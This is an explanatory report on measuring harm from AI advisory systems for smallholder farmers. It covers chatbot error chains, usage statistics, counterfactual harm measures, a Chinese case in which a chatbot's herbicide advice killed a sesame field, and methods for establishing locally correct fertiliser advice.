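# Evaluating harm from AI advisory systems for smallholder farmers

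## What AI farm advisors are and how their advice reaches farmers

An AI farm advisor is a computer system that advises farmers on what to do or what to expect, such as when to plant, what is eating the maize, how much fertiliser to buy, or whether the rains will come late. Governments, charities and companies now run such systems for smallholders, who farm small plots, usually under two hectares, mostly with family labour. A household that follows a bad recommendation can lose its seed, its cash or a whole season's harvest. It is therefore important to find out beforehand how often the advice is wrong for a given field, whether it is stated with more certainty than its record justifies, and whether one mistake could reach a whole district at once. This requires knowing what the systems are, what they replace, and where mistakes can arise.

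### Smallholders and extension

The world has more than 570 million farms, most of them family farms of under two hectares, according to *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026). The paper summarizes the AIEP Initiative, in which five teams used Gates Foundation funding to build AI advisors for farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar.

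The older answer to farmers' questions is extension, the public or private service that brings agronomic advice to farmers, traditionally through agents who travel to villages. It is thin. India has about 200,000 active public agents, or one for every 1,150 farmers, writes Pethe (2026), in *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, against a recommended one for every 750. For Kenya Pethe gives one for every 5,000, against a recommended 400. The Kenyan number is soft: Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues (2024), in *Farmer.Chat*, give a range from 1,000 to 5,000 farmers per agent, and the low end goes back to a government document of 2012. Most countries have one agent for every 1,000 to 2,000 farmers, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*

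With one agent per 1,150 farmers, an agent who did nothing but visit farms, 250 days a year, would have to see four or five farmers a day to reach each of them once a year. With one agent per 5,000 farmers, the agent would have to see twenty a day. A yearly visit would also be little help against a pest that appeared the week after it.

Pethe reports that government agents reach about 10% of Indian farm households and are 22 times more likely to reach large farmers than those with less than a hectare. In the main season of 2019, about 42% of Indian agricultural households got technical advice from any source. Part of that advice came from the dealers who sell seed, fertiliser and pesticide, and who earn more when they recommend more. Without an AI advisor, many smallholders would therefore rely on a dealer or a neighbour, or get no advice.

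### Four kinds of AI advisor

Chatbots such as FarmerChat, from the non-profit Digital Green, get most of the attention. FarmerChat takes questions by voice, text or photograph. The Indian state of Maharashtra runs MahaVISTAAR, which searches material from research institutes and the agriculture department, then gives a short answer for the farmer's village or district and cites its source (World Bank, *Small AI Transforms Farming in India*, 2026). India's national government has BharatVistaar, whose voice assistant, Bharati, farmers can reach with an ordinary phone call (Indian Cooperative, *'Bharati AI' Offers One-Call Farm Advice*, 2026).

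Photo diagnosis tools have a narrower task, which is to match a photograph of a damaged leaf or an insect to a known pest or disease. India's National Pest Surveillance System, one such tool, covers 73 crops and 436 pests, and more than 10,000 extension workers use it, according to the Press Information Bureau's *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (2026). Farmers often receive its diagnosis through a trained person. On Kerala's KATHIR platform, farmers upload the photographs themselves.

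Fertiliser recommendation engines combine soil data with information about the crop and plot to produce a nutrient plan. According to the World Bank, iSDA's Virtual Agronomist has done this over WhatsApp for more than 350,000 plots in seven African countries. An error in the recommended amount can be large or small, and it wastes money if the amount is too high or reduces yield if it is too low.

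Unlike the other kinds of advice, forecast messages go to farmers who haven't asked for them. A weather model produces a forecast, an agency words it, and a government system sends it by text or recorded voice to every phone number on a list. In 2025, India sent forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 39 million farmers this way, with help from Precision Development (PxD), a non-profit that works on phone-based advice, according to PxD's *2025 Annual Impact Report*.

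These four types overlap. FarmerChat accepts photographs, and a chatbot may quote a forecast. PxD's PaddyAI does not fit neatly into any of them. It helps the organisation's agronomists prepare thousands of tailored versions of a message, which farmers then receive as voice calls or texts. Kisan e-Mitra, a well-known Indian system, is outside the scope of this report because the over 9.5 million queries it has answered concern a cash benefit scheme (Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare, *Outcome of Digital Agriculture Initiatives*, 2026).

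### One question, eight steps

Collis and colleagues trace a single call through the kind of chatbot their teams built. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, where the rain is late, calls the service, hears a short introduction and asks in Swahili when she should plant. A synthetic voice answers five to eight seconds later. In that time the system performs eight operations, each of which can introduce its own kind of mistake.

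A speech recognition model first turns the recording into text. These models can struggle with farm vocabulary because words that are common in agriculture are rare in general speech. The teams found that a model transcribed "mushraum", a Hindi pronunciation of "mushroom", as "machchharon", which was then translated into English as "mosquitoes". The farmer got an irrelevant answer.

Next, a model translates the question into English, the language of most vetted farming material. Hindi speakers spell paddy, the rice crop, as dhaan or dhan, and two of the best translation models translated some of these spellings as "money". Mistakes like these are easy to notice. Confusing one pest with another is worse, because the farmer hears a sensible reply about the wrong pest.

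In the third step, classification, the system labels the question as one about beans that needs weather information. A wrong crop label causes errors in every later step. If the weather label is missing, the farmer gets the usual planting calendar in a year when it doesn't fit the weather.

The system then requests a forecast from an outside weather service. The forecast may be inaccurate, or it may be for the wrong part of the county. The farmer named only her county, Embu, which runs from the wet slopes of Mount Kenya down to dry lowlands.

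The fifth step is retrieval, the first half of a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can answer from its training data alone, but then nobody controls which information it uses. With RAG, the developers assemble a library of documents they have checked. In FarmerChat, as Singh and colleagues describe it, software cuts these documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system finds passages with similar meaning and gives them to the language model along with the question. For the Embu farmer, these passages would be planting advice and calendars for beans in Kenya.

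A passage can closely match the meaning of a farmer's question but cover the wrong place or year. For example, a bean calendar for another part of Kenya reads almost like the one for Embu. The library may also have nothing on the farmer's crop, or hold an outdated guideline. The AIEP teams each used from dozens to more than 100 sources, and checking them was slow, manual and ongoing.

In the sixth step, the language model writes the answer from the question, the forecast and the passages. The typical mistake here is hallucination, a fluent statement with no basis in that material, such as a made-up date, dose or product. RAG makes hallucinations easier to trace because developers can compare the answer with the passages. Collis and colleagues still call RAG "not a full safety mechanism".

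The last two steps translate the answer into Swahili and turn it into speech. A lost "not", a wrong unit or a garbled number in these steps can make advice wrong even if it was correct in English, and a farmer on a basic phone has no text to check it against.

Small errors add up across the eight steps. If each step works 99% of the time and any failure spoils the answer, about one answer in thirteen goes wrong (0.99^8 ≈ 0.92). At 97% per step, more than one in five do. These rates are invented, and in a real chain an early error doesn't always spoil the answer, because a language model can often make sense of a garbled question. But components that work well separately can work poorly together. Three of the AIEP partners trained a speech model for Gikuyu, a Kenyan language, that was the best available at the time. When they combined it with translation, performance was much poorer, possibly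 because the models handled the marks over Gikuyu vowels differently.

Newer models can do several of these steps at once, which reduces delay and removes some of the points where errors can enter, but also removes intermediate text that a developer could inspect. Farmers don't necessarily get the newest model, however. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) describes FarmerChat as using fine-tuned versions of efficient models such as GPT-4o Mini, released in 2024, rather than relying only on the largest ones.

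Farmers may be unable to understand or act on advice even when it is correct. In a survey of over 800 users of the AIEP services, a third said the information was not easy to understand. The respondents were unusually well educated, with 30% holding a degree or similar qualification, so smallholders in general probably find it harder to understand. Among respondents who had not applied the information, half said they lacked the money or the recommended inputs.

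### How many farmers the services reach

Operators publish large usage figures that measure different things. In February 2026, Digital Green said FarmerChat had over one million users. A month later, *AI for agriculture* (Cserep, 2026) gave the same figure as the number of downloads.

Many farmers who download FarmerChat never ask it a question. Digital Green's *FarmerChat V2 is here, and farmers are asking more than ever* (2026), published in July when a rebuilt version came out, reports that roughly one in five people who download an app never open it. Of those who open FarmerChat, 56% to 60% now ask a question, depending on the country, up from 37% to 45% before the rebuild. At those rates, about 450 to 480 of every 1,000 people who download the app ask a question.

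Digital Green's *Local Knowledge for Farmers at Scale* says that 70% of active users apply advice within 30 days. The July post applies the same 70% to all 1.7 million farmers "reached", which would mean that nearly 1.2 million farmers acted on advice. The figure for active users is more reliable. Even if everyone who asked a question counted as active, 70% of them would be 310 to 340 farmers per 1,000 downloads, based on farmers' own reports. For India alone, the share is about 60% of active users, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. The survey firm 60 Decibels, which interviewed 450 Kenyan users, warns in *Lean Data Insights For Digital Green* (2025) that downloads and registrations do not reflect what farmers experience.

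App download figures can also be too low, because they leave out people who get the advice second-hand. FarmerChat's Kenyan users, for example, include extension agents and "lead farmers", each of whom supports 15 to 30 others.

Indian government figures need the same care. BharatVistaar launched on 17 February 2026 and by July had handled over 7.2 million queries from over 300,000 farmers, or about 24 per farmer. FarmerChat's June totals of 8 million answers and 1.6 million farmers average five per farmer over a much longer period. The two operators probably count farmers differently. Weather messages reach far more farmers than either service, about 52.8 million according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026) (a crore is ten million).

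| Service | Downloads | Farmers served or messaged | Farmers who say they acted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FarmerChat | over 1 million (March 2026) | 1.7 million (July 2026) | about 70% of active users | Cserep; Digital Green |
| MahaVISTAAR | over 3 million (August 2026) | – | – | World Bank |
| BharatVistaar | – | over 300,000 (July 2026) | – | Press Information Bureau |
| Indian AI weather messages | not applicable | about 52.8 million (July 2026) | 31–52% of those surveyed (2025 season) | IndiAgri; Press Information Bureau |
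| PaddyAI pilot, coffee farmers | not applicable | 57,592 (2025) | – | PxD |

So far, forecasts account for most of the reach. PxD served 46.4 million people in 2025, and 39 million of them received its monsoon forecasts. PaddyAI, its generative AI project, reached about one in 800.

Chatbots are spreading, though. Besides the new FarmerChat, there were reports in the second half of 2026 of a generative assistant for Kerala's KATHIR. In October, Lesotho's government was developing its own chatbot, according to Whitehead (2026). In November, the Indian state of Telangana announced AI advice in Telugu, according to the newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

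The number of farmers an AI advisor reaches does not show whether its advice is good. When asked in parliament in February 2026 whether it had evaluated its digital farming programmes, India's agriculture ministry said yes, but listed mostly counts of farmers, plots and queries. In July it told parliament that it had made no specific assessment of AI's impact on agriculture. Three sources of evidence could fill that gap. Answer tests compare an AI advisor's replies with those of experts or with official guidance. Field measurements check its recommendations against the soil, the pest or the weighed harvest on actual plots. Randomised trials give the service to a randomly chosen group of farmers and compare their results with those of farmers who did not receive it.

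## What counts as harm, and compared with what

An evaluator has to decide what counts as harm before running an answer test or a trial. An AI advisor harms a farmer when its advice leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. The counterfactual is what she would have done and earned without the advice. A bad season alone doesn't prove harm, because she might have done just as badly without the advice.

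Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give this idea a formula. If U is how well off the farmer ends up, then:

harm = max(0, U without the advice − U with it)

benefit = max(0, U with the advice − U without it)

A farmer who earned $200 with the advice but would have earned $260 without it was harmed by $60, even though she made money. If she had lost $50 but would otherwise have lost $90, the advice would have benefited her by $40. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the advice, so Richens and colleagues average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

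### Harm, error and bad luck

An error is advice that was wrong given what anyone could have known at the time. It does no harm if nobody follows it, and a farmer may even gain from following it if she would otherwise have done something worse. For example, an app that recommends 20% too much fertiliser saves money for a farmer whose dealer would have sold her twice what she needed.

Good advice can also lead to losses. Suppose that $40 of fertiliser adds $100 to a harvest in a normal year and nothing in a drought, and that drought comes one year in five. Advice to buy it is sound, because the farmer gains an average of $40 a year (0.8 × $60 − 0.2 × $40). In a drought year she loses both her harvest and the $40 she spent on fertiliser. The drought would have taken the harvest anyway. The fertiliser money is harm under the formula, since she would have kept it without the advice, yet the advisor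 made no error. It seems best to count this money as a loss from following the advice, because leaving it out would hide a real risk. But it shouldn't count as evidence that the advice was wrong, since the advice is sound when normal years are included.

Harm to farmers takes several forms, and weighing the harvest catches only some of them.

| Kind of harm | How advice can cause it | What the weighed harvest leaves out |
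|---|---|---|
| Lost crop | A herbicide that kills the crop; planting too early | Little |
| Wasted inputs | Fertiliser that the soil did not need | The money, since the harvest looks normal |
| Debt | Inputs bought on credit for a crop that fails | Repayments that outlast the season |
| Poisoning | A wrong dose; no mention of gloves or a mask | Illness, sometimes in people who never asked for advice |
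| Environmental damage | Spraying too much or too often | Dead bees, dirty water, resistant pests |
| Forgone gains | Mediocre advice in place of better advice | The larger harvest that the farmer never had |

Debt can make the harm from one bad purchase last for years. Huanqiu's *播下白术种子,却长出满地杂草?* describes a case from Jiangxi province in China that did not involve AI. In 2024 a grower named Wang Jianwei borrowed money to buy seed for a medicinal herb from an online seller who promised 85% germination. Mostly weeds grew on his 50 rented mu (3.3 hectares). He lost around a million yuan and still had to repay the loan.

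### Choosing the counterfactual

The same advice can help or harm a farmer depending on what she would have done without it. Suppose a farmer with sick maize would earn $200 if she did nothing, $230 if she asked a dealer, $260 if she asked an extension agent and $220 if she followed an AI advisor. Following the AI advisor leaves her $20 better off if she would otherwise have done nothing, but $10 worse off if she would have asked the dealer and $40 worse off if she would have asked the agent.

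The right comparison for measuring a service's effect is what its users would have done without it, which usually varies from user to user. If 60% would have done nothing, 30% would have gone to a dealer and 10% to an agent, they would have earned $215 on average. Compared with that, the AI advisor raises average earnings by $5 but harms 40% of its users.

Richens and colleagues think different purposes call for different baselines. In one of their examples, a doctor fails to give a treatment that guidelines require, and the patient dies. The natural comparison is with the treatment the doctor owed the patient. They say a passer-by who does nothing, and has no such duty, has failed to benefit the patient rather than harmed him. The same distinction applies to forgone gains. A charity whose chatbot can't answer a question has usually just failed to help. A government that cuts its extension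 staff because it now has a chatbot has taken away help that farmers had, and should compare the chatbot with the agents it let go.

### Average gain and the number who lose

Suppose 100 farmers follow an AI advisor's recommendation. Compared with what they would have earned otherwise, ninety gain $30 each and ten lose $150 each. The gains total $2,700 and the losses $1,500, so the average farmer is $12 better off, even though ten households may have lost their income for the season.

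Richens and colleagues use two imaginary treatments to show why the average isn't enough. The disease kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, but the second treatment kills 10% of all patients who would have recovered untreated, while the first kills none. Richens and colleagues therefore let a decision-maker give harm extra weight. In the farm example, the recommendation becomes a bad one if a dollar of harm counts for more than $1.80 of benefit, so someone who counts losses double would reject it.

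A trial can measure the $12 much more easily than it can count the ten losers, because researchers see each household's outcome either with the service or without it, never both. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) works out how much they can still learn. Suppose 60% of households have a good season without the service and 70% have one with it. The service may have rescued 10% and harmed nobody, or it may have rescued 40% and harmed 30%. Both possibilities fit the data, and a larger trial would not distinguish them. The share harmed lies between zero and 30%.

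Information about the farmers can narrow this range. Suppose half of the households have irrigation, and their share of good seasons rises from 60% to 90%, while among the other half it falls from 60% to 50%. Then the service must have harmed at least a tenth of the households without irrigation, or 5% of the total. Some farmers may be harmed even if every group gains on average. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2024) adds mild assumptions about how a person's two possible outcomes are related, and finds that a treatment with a positive average effect in a group can still be certain to harm many of its members.

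Some statisticians prefer not to measure harm by counting the people who end up worse off. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) use invented trials to compare three options for tuberculosis by the share of patients who would do worse under one option than another. By this measure, strong antibiotics do at least as well as no treatment, and weak antibiotics do at least as well as strong ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would, so the ranking is circular. All three options have the same average score on a six-point scale of outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud would judge by that average, with the scale set to reflect how bad each outcome is.

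Headcounts are open to criticism because they treat a $1 loss and a $150 loss alike. The formula from Richens and colleagues includes the size of the loss, and with no extra weight on harm it ranks options the same way as the average. For farm advice, an evaluator can avoid circular rankings by comparing every option with the same baseline. The evaluator should report the average, how many farmers are likely to lose, and how much they would lose, because a farmer deciding whether to trust a service would want to know all three.

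### Why the same loss weighs more on the poor

A household that lives on $2,000 for the season might respond to a $150 loss by putting off buying a phone. A household that lives on $200 would have only $50 left, and may have to eat its seed or sell an animal it needs for ploughing, and so start the next season poorer.

Economists often model this by assuming that each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being (in symbols, U = log of income). On that assumption, the $150 loss reduces well-being about 18 times as much for the household with $200 as for the one with $2,000. A farmer who doesn't know whether she will be among the ninety or the ten should then follow the recommendation only if she has more than about $220 for the season, even though it gains $12 on average. The model leaves out debt and hunger, so the true threshold is probably higher.

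### The sesame field in Chuzhou

In July 2026 a 67-year-old farmer named Wu, from Chuzhou in Anhui, China, lost about 10 hectares of sesame after following a chatbot's advice. The closest account to first-hand is 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), a repost of an article by the outlet Litchi News. The Litchi News reporter interviewed Wu and read his chat history.

Wu had used the app for over a year, asking when to spray and when to fertilise. He doubted it at first, but the answers were fairly good and in time he just followed its advice. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* reports that on 10 July he asked about weeds in his rice, then about weeds and insects in his sesame, and then said he wanted to spray by drone. The app produced a full plan with two insecticides and the herbicides haloxyfop-P-methyl and fomesafen. Wu sprayed the whole field. He said that the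 next day the sesame was dying faster than the weeds.

Fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds in soybean fields. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* notes that sesame is also a broadleaf plant. A nearby pesticide dealer told Litchi News that farmers can't spray fomesafen on sesame. An agricultural technician said that some other crops tolerate it if the farmer aims it only at the weeds, but that spraying a whole field would certainly kill the crop. So the advice was wrong, and following it very probably killed Wu's crop.

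It was also harm compared with any plausible alternative. If Wu had done nothing, his sesame would have been weedy but alive. He could also have asked for help. *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (百姓关注, 2026) reports that Anhui has a free farm advice hotline, 12316, and township technicians who visit fields. The dealer who spoke to Litchi News also knew the right answer.

The size of the harm is less clear. Press reports put the loss at about 150,000 yuan, a little over $20,000, without explaining the estimate. Weeds would have taken part of the crop anyway. *Status and suggestions for weed control in sesame fields in China* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), based on a survey of the main growing areas, found that broadleaf weeds are a common problem and that farmers have too few suitable herbicides against them. But the damage may last beyond the season. *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, from the agriculture department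 of the northern province of Heilongjiang (黑龙江省农业农村厅), advises against planting maize, rice, rapeseed and many other crops for a year after a high dose of fomesafen. Chuzhou is much warmer, which should help the chemical break down, and the press reports do not give Wu's dose.

No report describes a laboratory test of the plants. The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) says technicians inspected the field, but in the Litchi News article the technician only comments on the herbicide. When Wu asked the chatbot what had gone wrong, it named fomesafen, but its answer isn't independent evidence. The company said its app had no knowledge base of its own and assembled answers from public web pages. It said it would look for the page responsible, but had not reported back when Litchi News published. 百姓关注 identifies the app as Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot,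 while most other outlets don't name it.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the loss. Wu said that a single reminder to be careful would have saved his crop. The platform did have a small-print notice above the chat saying that AI answers may be wrong and should be checked, but he had never noticed it. A lawyer quoted in 愛傳媒's *全都問、全部信 陸農夫照著AI噴農藥 150畝芝麻枯死* (2026) said that liability could depend on how prominent the platform's warning was, what the pesticide seller told Wu and whether he read the label.

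The case shows that a chatbot's advice can destroy a crop, but it is almost no evidence of how often this happens, because nobody knows how many farmers asked similar questions and got good answers. Wu's farm is also five times the usual size limit for a smallholding, and he used a general chatbot rather than a farm service with a checked library. Basic facts can also change as the story spreads. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, gives the area as 150 acres instead of 150 mu, which makes the field six times its actual size.

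### The argument for early deployment

People who want AI advisors in farmers' hands soon can accept everything above and still object that critics compare the advisors with a perfect agronomist. Their argument has three premises:

1. Most smallholders now get little advice.
2. The sources they do have, such as input dealers, also make mistakes.
3. AI advisors improve as farmers use them.

They conclude that an imperfect service is better than waiting, because each season of delay leaves farmers with something worse.

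Advice is scarce, and Pethe notes that women, farmers on dry land and those in remote areas are especially likely to go without it. But a farmer without advice still has her own experience, and her usual methods seldom kill a whole field overnight. If Wu had never asked a chatbot, he would probably still have had a crop. Supporters can reply that the losses from missing advice are just as real but much less visible, since newspapers don't report on maize that armyworm ate because nobody recognised the pest in time. This reply is strong for pests and diseases, where doing nothing leads to large losses, but weaker for a farmer whose usual practice already works.

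Another objection is that many farmers lack money more than knowledge. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer whose app correctly identifies armyworm but recommends a spray she can't afford, so she gains nothing from the diagnosis. Some useful advice costs nothing to follow, though, such as a better planting date or a warning not to buy a product that won't work.

Supporters of AI advisors can easily find fault with pesticide dealers. In Bangladesh, nearly 80% of farmers rely on dealers' recommendations when they choose pesticides, according to the PlantwisePlus Blog (2026), and the country sets no minimum training for its almost 100,000 registered dealers. That makes mistakes likely, but doesn't show that an AI advisor makes fewer or milder ones. A chatbot that names the wrong herbicide can destroy a farmer's crop, which is worse than a dealer selling her a bottle she doesn't need. Evaluators could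 compare the two directly by adapting the method of Chen, Bai and colleagues (2024), who used simulated customers to study what Chinese pesticide retailers recommend. The same customers could also put their questions to a chatbot. Without such a comparison, dealers' mistakes are a reason to test AI advisors against dealers, but not yet to prefer them.

The premise about improvement through use is the weakest of the three. Developers do learn from real questions, including which words their speech models mishear and which crops their libraries lack, but they rarely learn how the harvest turned out. User satisfaction is a poor substitute. Collis and colleagues report that the AIEP services in Kenya and Bihar had an average net promoter score of 60, compared with 26 and 40 for other digital farm services in the two places. (The score is the percentage of users who would strongly recommend a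 service minus the percentage who would not.) This is good evidence that farmers like the services, but farmers can like a service that gives bad advice. Wu would presumably have recommended his chatbot before 10 July. Collis and colleagues describe rigorous studies of yields and livelihoods as the next step.

Fairness is also a concern, because early users are harmed by mistakes that later users avoid. Supporters can answer that this is true of any new farm technology, and that operators could compensate the farmers they harm. In Chuzhou, the company had done no more than record Wu's loss by the time Litchi News published its story.

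Whether it is worth delaying release to test a system depends on how much harm the testing would prevent. If a million farmers followed the recommendation with the average gain of $12, waiting one season would cost them $12 million. Suppose that testing in that season let the developers remove half of the harmful cases, so that 50,000 households broke even instead of losing $150 each. Farmers would then gain an extra $7.5 million every season and recover the cost of the delay during the second season after release. If testing removed only a tenth of the harmful cases, recovering it would take eight seasons. These numbers are invented, so the two sides would need to find out how much harm a test would catch and whether farmers must wait while it runs. An operator could, for example, offer planting dates early and hold back herbicide recommendations until agronomists have checked them, because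 one wrong herbicide can destroy a field.

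## Locally wrong advice and how to establish what is right for a field

Advice can be true in general and still cost a particular farmer money, so an agronomist who checks an AI advisor's recommendations before release can't rely on a textbook alone. Advice is locally correct when it is right for the farmer's own crop, field, season and market. The evidence an evaluator uses to decide this is called the ground truth, and it can range from an expert's opinion to a weighed harvest.

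### How good fertiliser advice can lose money

Nitrogen fertiliser makes maize grow better on most fields. Suppose an AI advisor recommends 50 kg of nitrogen, which costs $75, and maize sells for $0.25 per kg. On soil that responds well, each kilogram of nitrogen adds 20 kg of maize. The farmer harvests an extra 1,000 kg, worth $250, and gains $175. On unresponsive soil, each kilogram of nitrogen adds only 5 kg of maize. The extra harvest is then worth $62.50, so she loses $12.50 and the time she spent spreading the fertiliser.

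She breaks even at a response of 6 kg of maize per kg of nitrogen, which is the price of nitrogen divided by the price of maize (1.50 / 0.25). Agronomists often want the extra harvest to be worth at least twice the cost before they recommend an input, which would require a response of 12.

The prices and responses are invented, but real fields vary about as much. Roobroeck, Palm and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing and understanding non-responsiveness of maize and soybean to fertilizer applications*, planted fertilised and unfertilised plots side by side on farms in four African countries. The fertilised maize got 100 kg of nitrogen per hectare, plus phosphorus and potassium. They called a field non-responsive if the fertiliser added less than half a tonne of maize per hectare, which is 5 kg of maize per kg of nitrogen. Over two seasons, 14% of the maize trials in Tanzania were non-responsive,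 15% in Kenya, 34% in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 55% in Nigeria.

Suppose 55% of a district's fields are like the unresponsive soil in the example and the rest are like the responsive soil. A message telling every farmer to buy fertiliser would then earn them $72 each on average, but more than half would lose money. An evaluator who checked only whether the advice suited the district as a whole would approve it.

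The same advice can be right for different farmers for opposite reasons. In *Understanding variability in crop response to fertilizer and amendments in sub-Saharan Africa*, Kihara, Nziguheba and colleagues (2016) found that about a quarter of maize fields did not respond to any nutrient they tried. Some of these fields were fertile and yielded 4 to 5 tonnes per hectare anyway. Others stayed below 2 tonnes whatever the researchers added. "Don't buy fertiliser" is right for both groups of farmers, but the second group still has an undiagnosed problem.

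### Season, price, variety, supply and law

Advice that was right for a field last year can be wrong this year. Roobroeck and colleagues found that the average response to fertiliser at the Congolese and Tanzanian sites was about 0.75 tonnes per hectare higher in one season than in the other. At $0.25 per kg, that difference is worth nearly $190 per hectare.

Prices matter most on middling soil. If each kilogram of nitrogen adds 8 kg of maize, the farmer in the example gains $25 when maize sells for $0.25 per kg and loses $15 when it sells for $0.15. An AI advisor that has perfect data on her soil can still give her the wrong advice if it uses last year's maize price.

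Varieties of the same crop can mature weeks apart, so a planting date that suits a fast-maturing variety may leave a slower one short of water at the end of the rains. A recommendation also fails if no shop within reach sells the product, a common problem among the AIEP users who had not acted on the advice they heard.

Pesticide advice must also be legal. Governments register each product for particular crops, so a spray that is legal on tomatoes in one country may be banned in the next, or registered there only for cotton. This is the easiest kind of local error to catch, because an evaluator can look the product up in the national register. The evaluator can also call a few shops to find out whether they stock it. It is much harder to find out how a field will respond to fertiliser.

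### Expert opinion, official guidance and research stations

The quickest way to establish the right answer is to have an agronomist read the farmer's question and either write a correct answer or mark the AI advisor's answer as right or wrong. This takes minutes per question, and expert-written answer sets cover hundreds of questions. However, the agronomist doesn't see the field or know which of the farmer's fields the question is about, and those fields can differ a lot. According to *Is soil analysis data of real value for smallholder farmers?*, a conference abstract from Wageningen University, farmers already know that their manured fields are much better than the others.

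Evaluators can measure part of this error by having two agronomists, at least one of them from the district, answer the same questions separately. If the two disagree on 20% of the questions, an AI advisor that agrees with the first agronomist 80% of the time is doing as well as the second.

Official recommendations are free to look up and usually based on some field trials, but often too few. *Models for predicting nutrient availability* describes fertiliser recommendations in sub-Saharan Africa as often "blanket", meaning the same for a whole region or country. They don't always account for soil type, climate zone or even the crop. Kenya's official fertiliser package, for example, lost money for many farmers. An AI advisor that repeats such a recommendation word for word would score perfectly when graded against it, even where the recommendation is locally wrong.

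On a research station, scientists grow the crop on their own land and keep everything the same except the treatment they are testing. This is a good way to learn what fertiliser does to maize, but the results don't reliably predict what it will do for a farmer who has to weed late because she is also working on someone else's land. It is easy to rely on published station results because they are free and a new station trial takes at least a season. *Assessing genetic and agronomic gains in rice yield in sub-Saharan Africa* (Ibrahim and Saito, 2022) reviewed 40 African rice studies, 70% of which took place on research stations.

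### Why trial results shrink on ordinary farms

Moving a trial to a farmer's field solves only part of the problem. Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions*, studied fertiliser trials with 336 farmers in western Kenya. The farmers looked after the plots, but the researchers supplied almost all the inputs, and an agronomist led the planting, fertilising and harvesting. Villagers had nominated half of the farmers as good farmers, and the researchers chose the other half at random.

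The team then estimated what ordinary farmers would gain on their ordinary plots. They report the value-cost ratio, which is the value of the extra harvest divided by the cost of the extra inputs. The farmer loses money if the ratio is below 1.

| How the researchers calculated the gain | Maize | Soybean |
|---|---|---|
| Usual agronomic method | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Counting missing plants and failed plots | 4.0 | 6.3 |
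| Also adjusting to ordinary care, soils and farmers | 4.2 | 0.6 |

Agronomists sometimes calculate yields as if every plant had survived, and leave out plots that failed completely. In these trials a third of the soybean plants were missing, so counting the losses halved the yield gain. Counting them made little difference to the gain for maize, because the fertiliser also helped maize plants survive (91% on fertilised plots, 79% on unfertilised ones), a benefit that the usual method leaves out.

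Farmers also managed the trial plots better than their other fields, which raised the apparent gain for both crops. On the plots they chose for the trials, the maize package worked less well than it would have elsewhere on the same farms, while the soybean package worked better. After all the adjustments, the maize package was profitable for about 85% of farmers and the soybean package for only 47%.

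An evaluator therefore can't correct trial results by taking off a fixed percentage. A 30% cut would have left soybean looking like an excellent investment and made maize look worse than it was. The adjusted figures are uncertain because they come from a statistical model that explains only about a quarter to a third of the variation in gains, and because farmers who kept using the soybean package might learn to manage it better. But the ratios also leave out labour, and including it would lower them all.

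The trials ran for three seasons, and most farmers missed at least one. Those who took part in all three had better results, so analysing only their plots would have overstated the gain by 28% for maize and 64% for soybean. An operator that surveys only the farmers who still use its app could overstate the app's benefit for the same reason.

### Soil tests and soil maps

To test the soil in a single field, someone takes soil from several spots, mixes it into one sample and sends it to a laboratory. A formula then turns the nutrient measurements into a fertiliser rate. Schut and Giller (2020), in *Soil-based, field-specific fertilizer recommendations are a pipe-dream*, calculated how much ordinary sampling and laboratory errors affect the recommended rate. Even with error estimates that they consider conservative, the 90% confidence interval was 86 to 186 kg per hectare for nitrogen and 0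 to 58 kg per hectare for phosphorus.

At $1.50 per kg, the farmer's nitrogen bill could range from $129 to $279 per hectare. If an AI advisor recommends 100 kg and a soil test recommends 150 kg, the test is too imprecise to show that the advisor is wrong.

A laboratory can also be consistently wrong. *Understanding fertilizer adoption and effectiveness on maize in Zambia* relied on a laboratory without formal accreditation. Testing the same soil twice can show whether such a laboratory's results are repeatable, but only samples with known contents can show whether they are correct. Evaluators should include a few of these samples without telling the laboratory which they are.

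Soil analysis is expensive, according to the Wageningen abstract, which makes cheap field kits attractive. But IFDC, an organisation that works on fertiliser and soils, notes that the kits generally measure only acidity and the main nutrients. For some kits, nobody has yet confirmed that following the results raises yields.

Many farmers will never have a soil test, so an AI advisor may look up their soil on a map. The Kenyan services that Collis and colleagues describe used maps from iSDA, the maker of Virtual Agronomist. *Accuracy of regional-to-global soil maps for on-farm decision-making* (Maynard, Yeboah and colleagues, 2023) compared iSDA's map and three others with 6,514 soil profiles from smallholdings in Ghana. The maps gave the right texture class, such as sandy loam or clay, for only 8% to 14% of profiles. Field crews had judged texture by hand, and allowing for their errors raised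 the figure to between 38% and 64%.

The maps also overstated the land's suitability for maize at over 65% of the sites, which could lead farmers to spend money on fields that can't repay it. The comparison covered texture, stones and depth but not nutrients, so it isn't a direct test of fertiliser advice. The results are from Ghana and may not hold in Kenya, but they are a good reason to check a map against local soil samples before an AI advisor uses it.

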